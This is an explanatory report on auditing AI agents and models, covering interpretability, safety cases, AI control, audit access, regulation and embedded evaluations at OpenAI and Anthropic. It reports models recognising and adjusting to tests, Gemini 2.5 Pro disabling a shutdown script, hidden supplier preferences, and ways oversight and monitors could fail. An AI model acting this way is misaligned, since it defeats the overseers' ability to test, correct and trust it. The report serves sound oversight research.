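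One of its main examples was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about a test and one about real use, and used it to steer the activations away from those for the test prompt. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

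Sometimes the team didn't need the model's internals to explain its behavior. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although the behavior looked like a drive for self-preservation. When the team told it that shutting down came first, it always complied.

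The team still considers full reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated in 2025 that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people worked on it full time. One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important discoveries are almost impossible to plan for, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would be useful for.

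Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons can be understood directly. Preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that 2% to 4% remain unexplained. If this is right, inspectors could study the network itself and avoid the errors that autoencoders introduce.

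Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if they are right, an inspector would still need to know how the neurons work together to choose a supplier. In a model with a million neurons, 2% to 4% would be 20,000 to 40,000 neurons that nobody understands.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team had made fully understanding models a lower priority than work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was the need to investigate incidents such as the break-ins during hacking tests. Another was that models were becoming better at solving problems without written reasoning.

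The change of priorities at both companies is good evidence that inspectors won't be able to fully reverse-engineer models soon. It is much weaker evidence that full reverse-engineering is impossible, and Google DeepMind's team says it can't rule out success with more time and investment.

### How future models may become harder to inspect

Inspectors may also lose some of the access they have now. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and describes more than twenty ways models could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Several of these changes would affect the purchasing agent.

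| Possible change | Effect on the hospital's inspector |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in its internal state instead of in text | The inspector has no written reasoning to read |
| The agent stores its memories as lists of numbers | The inspector can't read its notes for signs of favouritism |
| The weights keep changing while the agent is in use | An audit may be out of date by the next order |
| Further training changes how the model represents concepts | A probe for favouritism may stop working, and a new one may be harder to train |
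| The model gets better at recognising tests and adjusting to them | Trial orders say less about real ones |

The report rates how likely each change is and how much it would harm oversight. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that the problem becomes as severe as stated before AI fully automates AI research. These ratings are judgements, and the experts disagreed about important points. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists some of these disagreements, including whether models that reason in their internal state will replace those that reason in text, which would deprive inspectors of one of their best sources of evidence.

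Taylor and colleagues consider white-box methods a promising fallback, but think they cannot yet make up for such losses. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, while more advanced tools remain experimental.

In a personal note, lead author Taylor describes today's oversight as "Not great, not terrible". People can usually catch models that deliberately do something bad, and can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of it. Behaviour the model isn't aware of is much harder to find, and a preference that appears only with a certain supplier code might be an example.

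The report recommends that developers keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, save enough records to reproduce an incident, and avoid training models against their most informative detectors. Taylor also wants researchers to find out which monitoring methods tend to fail together. In its contract, the hospital could require the vendor to keep the agent's notes in readable text, store complete logs, and give notice before switching to a model that reasons without writing its reasoning down.

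## How do the checks combine, and what can outsiders check today?

The inspector now has several kinds of evidence about the purchasing agent, but none covers every claim the vendor makes. To decide whether to use the agent, the hospital needs an argument that combines the evidence. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. It starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have begun to write them for their models.

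### A safety case for the purchasing agent

The hospital's main claim could be that, for the next six months, the agent can order supplies safely if a manager approves every order above $10,000. The claim covers only six months because the vendor will keep updating the agent. The vendor's five claims then become steps in the argument for it.

| Claim | Main evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
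|---|---|---|
| The inspected system is the one running | Hashes, a reproducible build and attestation | Whether someone has tampered with the chip |
| It can place a correct order | Tests: one successful trial order | Nothing |
| It cannot pay more than $10,000 without sign-off | Code: a proof about the payment program | Whether two orders for the same goods count as one |
| It errs in fewer than one order in 1,000 | Tests: 3,000 trial orders without an error, then checks on real orders | Kinds of order that never came up, such as those in a severe shortage |
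| It has no hidden preference for one supplier | Tests with swapped names, and a search of the model's internals | Rare triggers, and preferences unlike any that researchers have planted |

Only the last claim needs evidence from the model's internals, and it has the weakest support. In the earlier example, after an inspector who could find 16 of 20 planted preferences reported finding nothing, there was still a 2.4% chance that the model had a real one.

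The hospital can avoid relying on this claim by having the scaffold reject orders priced more than 2% above the lowest quotation. The claim in the safety case can then be that a hidden preference would cost the hospital little, with ordinary code as the evidence. Researchers call this approach AI control, because the argument has to hold even if the model is untrustworthy. It only works for harms that code can measure, so the rule would stop an overpriced order but not an order from a favoured supplier whose gloves tear.

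Writing out the argument can also reveal a missing claim. An agent that meets the error-rate claim could still make nine mistakes a year at a hospital that places 10,000 orders. If one of them is the wrong strength of a drug, it could kill a patient, and none of the vendor's five claims rules that out. The hospital therefore needs to add a claim to the argument, for example that a pharmacist checks every drug delivery before it reaches a ward, and support it with evidence that pharmacists catch such mistakes.

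A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people responsible for it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The hospital could guard against this by paying someone outside the project to look for reasons each step might be wrong.

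The argument holds only if every step does. Suppose the hospital is 99% sure of the identity claim, 99% sure of the payment limit, 95% sure of the error rate and 97.6% sure that there is no hidden preference. If these doubts are unrelated, it can be about 91% sure that all four claims are true. Connections between the doubts make little difference here, because the figure must lie between 90.6%, if no two claims could be false together, and 95%, if the doubts overlap as much as possible. But connections matter a great deal when two checks support the same claim.

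### Checks that fail together

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is untrustworthy. It runs two checks, a sandbox trial and a long interview by an automated auditor. A trustworthy agent always passes both, and an untrustworthy one passes each of them 20% of the time. After one pass, the chance that the agent is untrustworthy falls to

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 2.2%.

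If the checks fail independently, an untrustworthy agent passes both only 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%, of the time. Two passes then lower the chance to

(0.10 × 0.04) / (0.10 × 0.04 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.4%.

But if the untrustworthy agents that pass the trial are the same ones that pass the interview, an untrustworthy agent passes both 20% of the time. The chance stays at about 2%, and the hospital learns nothing from the second check.

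Real checks usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If an untrustworthy agent passes each check with probability q, and the correlation between the two results is ρ, it passes both with probability

q² + ρq(1 − q).

If an untrustworthy agent has a 20% chance of passing each check (q = 0.2) and its results on the two checks have a correlation of 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), it has a 12% chance of passing both. An agent that passes both then has a 1.3% chance of being untrustworthy, three times the figure for independent checks.

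The error from assuming independence grows with the number of checks. After five passes, assuming independence gives a chance of about one in 28,000, but if all five checks fail together, the chance is still one in 46.

Checks are most likely to fail together when they depend on the same thing. The trial and the interview both depend on how the agent behaves in front of an inspector, so an agent that recognises tests could pass both. A probe and a natural language autoencoder both read activations, so both would miss a preference triggered by a supplier code that never came up. The 2% price rule has neither weakness, so adding it to a sandbox trial would be more useful than running a second trial.

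An auditing game can measure how often two checks miss the same things. Suppose the inspector tries two checks on the 20 copies of the agent with planted preferences, and each check misses four. If the checks were independent, they would miss 0.8 copies in common on average, and three or more only 1.3% of the time, so an overlap of three would be good evidence that they tend to miss the same copies. An overlap of exactly two would be weak evidence, because it would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The AuditBench results are somewhat encouraging, because different tools often revealed different behaviours.

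### How much access does an audit need?

The inspector can run most of these checks only if the companies allow it. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A black-box tester can't study the parts of a system separately, so they may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. Good results on one set of inputs may not carry over to others, and a bad result gives little indication of its cause. Documents about the model's training would also help auditors decide where to look. Companies object that deeper access could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues replied that auditors could work on the company's premises or through controlled interfaces, under legal agreements.

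The same year, Cen and Alur concluded that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Black-box access gives evidence about the model that people will use, exposes few trade secrets and little private data, and lets auditors run the same tests on different companies' models. To decide how much more access an auditor needs, Cen and Alur compare an audit to a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with an assumption, for example that the model complies with the law, and looks for enough evidence to reject it. If queries can't produce enough evidence about a particular claim, the auditor has a case for more access.

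These positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. But not every claim about the purchasing agent requires black-box access. The payment limit, for example, depends only on the code and the account settings.

Later experiments give Casper and colleagues mixed support. Being allowed to train the models helped auditors catch one that was underperforming, and natural language autoencoders helped agents find a hidden motive. But the three best tools in the original AuditBench experiments needed only control over the raw input. For now, an auditor who has to choose would probably gain more from training records, permission to fine-tune and control over inputs than from reading activations.

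### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly required developers to disclose how they manage risks and have seldom given anyone else the right to check. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none can comply by disclosing that. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

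New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline may help investigators, but it doesn't give them access to the company.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The value of those audits will depend heavily on what the auditors can see.

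Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, which includes trying to make them misbehave and documenting the results. Providers run these tests themselves, although a voluntary code of practice asks them to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. This gives more access than the public disclosures in California and New York, but only a regulator can use it.

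None of these laws gives the hospital a right to inspect its own purchasing agent. The hospital can get that right only through its contract with the vendor.

### Do governments expect more than outsiders can check?

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments increasingly want evidence that models have no hidden objectives, but that behavioural tests can't provide it because a model can hide an objective during a test.

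An analysis published in May 2026 covered 21 governance instruments, including laws, guidelines and companies' voluntary frameworks. For each, it recorded what developers must document or test, which property of the model this assumes, what evidence the instrument accepts, and what level of access that evidence requires. It then compared the required access with the most that outside evaluators such as METR and AISI routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. It coded an instrument green if outsiders could already check its claims, amber if they could do so under special arrangements, and red if they would need access that nobody yet provides at scale.

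Sixteen instruments were amber and three were red. The red ones were SB 53, the EU's rules for high-risk systems, and SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The EU rules, for example, require that human overseers can "correctly interpret" a system's output, but don't specify how anyone would verify an interpretation. Singapore's AI Verify was the only instrument coded partly green. Its tests cover properties such as bias and robustness, which an outsider can measure with black-box access. A United Nations resolution received no colour.

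The coding has serious weaknesses. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal text. Their appendix refers to four red rows, but their table has three. SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act have the same access code but different colours. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, although the law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

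The red rating for SB 53 also depends on a broad reading of the law. The law accepts developers' own reports as evidence, which anyone can read. Seth and Sankarapu rated it red because they think these reports are meaningful only if developers can show that their models have no hidden objectives. The law itself requires only that developers assess catastrophic risks and disclose what they did.

The totals for each colour are therefore not very reliable, but the main argument doesn't depend on them. The auditing games also suggest that behavioural tests can miss a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability isn't mature enough to close the gap either. They would revise their view if, for example, outside evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

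As a remedy, they propose a pilot in which developers support a narrow claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, with three kinds of evidence from the model's internals. The developer would supply a probe that detects such requests with an AUROC of at least 0.95, an experiment in which disabling certain parts of the model makes refusals much rarer, and a comparison showing that those parts acquired this role during safety training. An outside verifier would try to reproduce this evidence on secure hardware and would publish the result whether or not it succeeded.

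The fixed threshold and the promise to publish would both improve on trusting the developer's report. However, all three kinds of evidence come from the same model's activations, and the verifier would run the developer's own code. The three could easily be wrong together, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears.

### The assessments inside OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this isn't enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The danger also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which aren't part of the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

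Some evaluators have already had access to more than finished models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers provided their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. The developers decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

The attack on Hugging Face increased the pressure for deeper access. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named the first four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for three of them. Transluce, the fourth,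 published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and versions saved during training, relevant training data, test results and flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor them and find faults | The models' internals |
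| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including anything that existing tests and monitors missed | Versions saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents |

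*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) states that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors.

Apollo's assessment resembles a small safety case. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a lack of recorded attempts is weak evidence if OpenAI couldn't have noticed one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this design, in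 which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific claims. This approach gives readers a clearer result than a general review of the company's safety would.

The assessors can publish their findings, within limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

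Transluce has similar terms for redactions and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete version. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing and office costs.

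Goodfire's work is different because it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve the models. Goodfire will also publish some results along the way. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should give it less weight as an independent check.

Critics object mainly that the access is much narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem really able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees can tell investigators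 what the investigation is missing. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This explains why the terms are provisional, but not why they fall short of the promise. Mowshowitz credits the company with voluntarily choosing credible assessors, but concludes that it hasn't met Altman's commitment. Both judgements seem right. An assessor who sees only selected records can find problems in them, but can't rule out problems elsewhere in the company.

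### Anthropic's broader access and heavier redactions

Anthropic has so far given much wider access to one organisation, METR. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions.

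The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

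The evaluators did disagree with the company in public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, they agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An earlier review had much weaker formal protections. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. The published text was therefore more complete than that of the November assessment, although the reviewers had seen far less.

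Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. It acknowledges that nobody has settled what evaluators should see, how they should report, or who should pay them.

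### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the promised evaluations produce useful results. To judge a reassuring report, an outsider needs to know how likely the evaluators would have been to write it if the company had a serious problem. The number of evaluators with access doesn't show this. The methods and evidence would help more, but Anthropic had redacted most of the important evidence in the November assessment, so outsiders have to rely largely on METR's skill and independence.

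Independence is also hard to verify. Transluce plans to report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs at the company being evaluated, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose if a competitor owns them, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also can't remove the worry that an evaluator who writes a harsh report might not be invited back.

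Even a modest bias would make a reassuring report less informative. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of having a serious problem, and an unbiased evaluator would miss such a problem 20% of the time. A reassuring report then lowers the chance to 2.2%, as in the hospital's first check. If the hope of future access raises the share of missed or softened findings to 40%, the same report lowers it only to 4.3%. Bak-Coleman's objections don't establish that any evaluator has softened a report, and METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that METR hasn't. But the gaps in AEF-1 make such a bias harder for outsiders to rule out.

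One proposed remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, since safety claims still rely on companies' own tests or on vendors they select. This would reduce the financial pressure on evaluators, but they would still need the companies' permission for access unless a law gave them a right to it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

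If the purchasing agent's vendor rents its model from one of these developers, the hospital could use a published assessment in its safety case, as long as the assessors examined the same version of the model. The hospital would still need its own inspector for anything the vendor had added, such as the payment code, the instructions or any fine-tuning on past orders, because the assessment wouldn't cover those.
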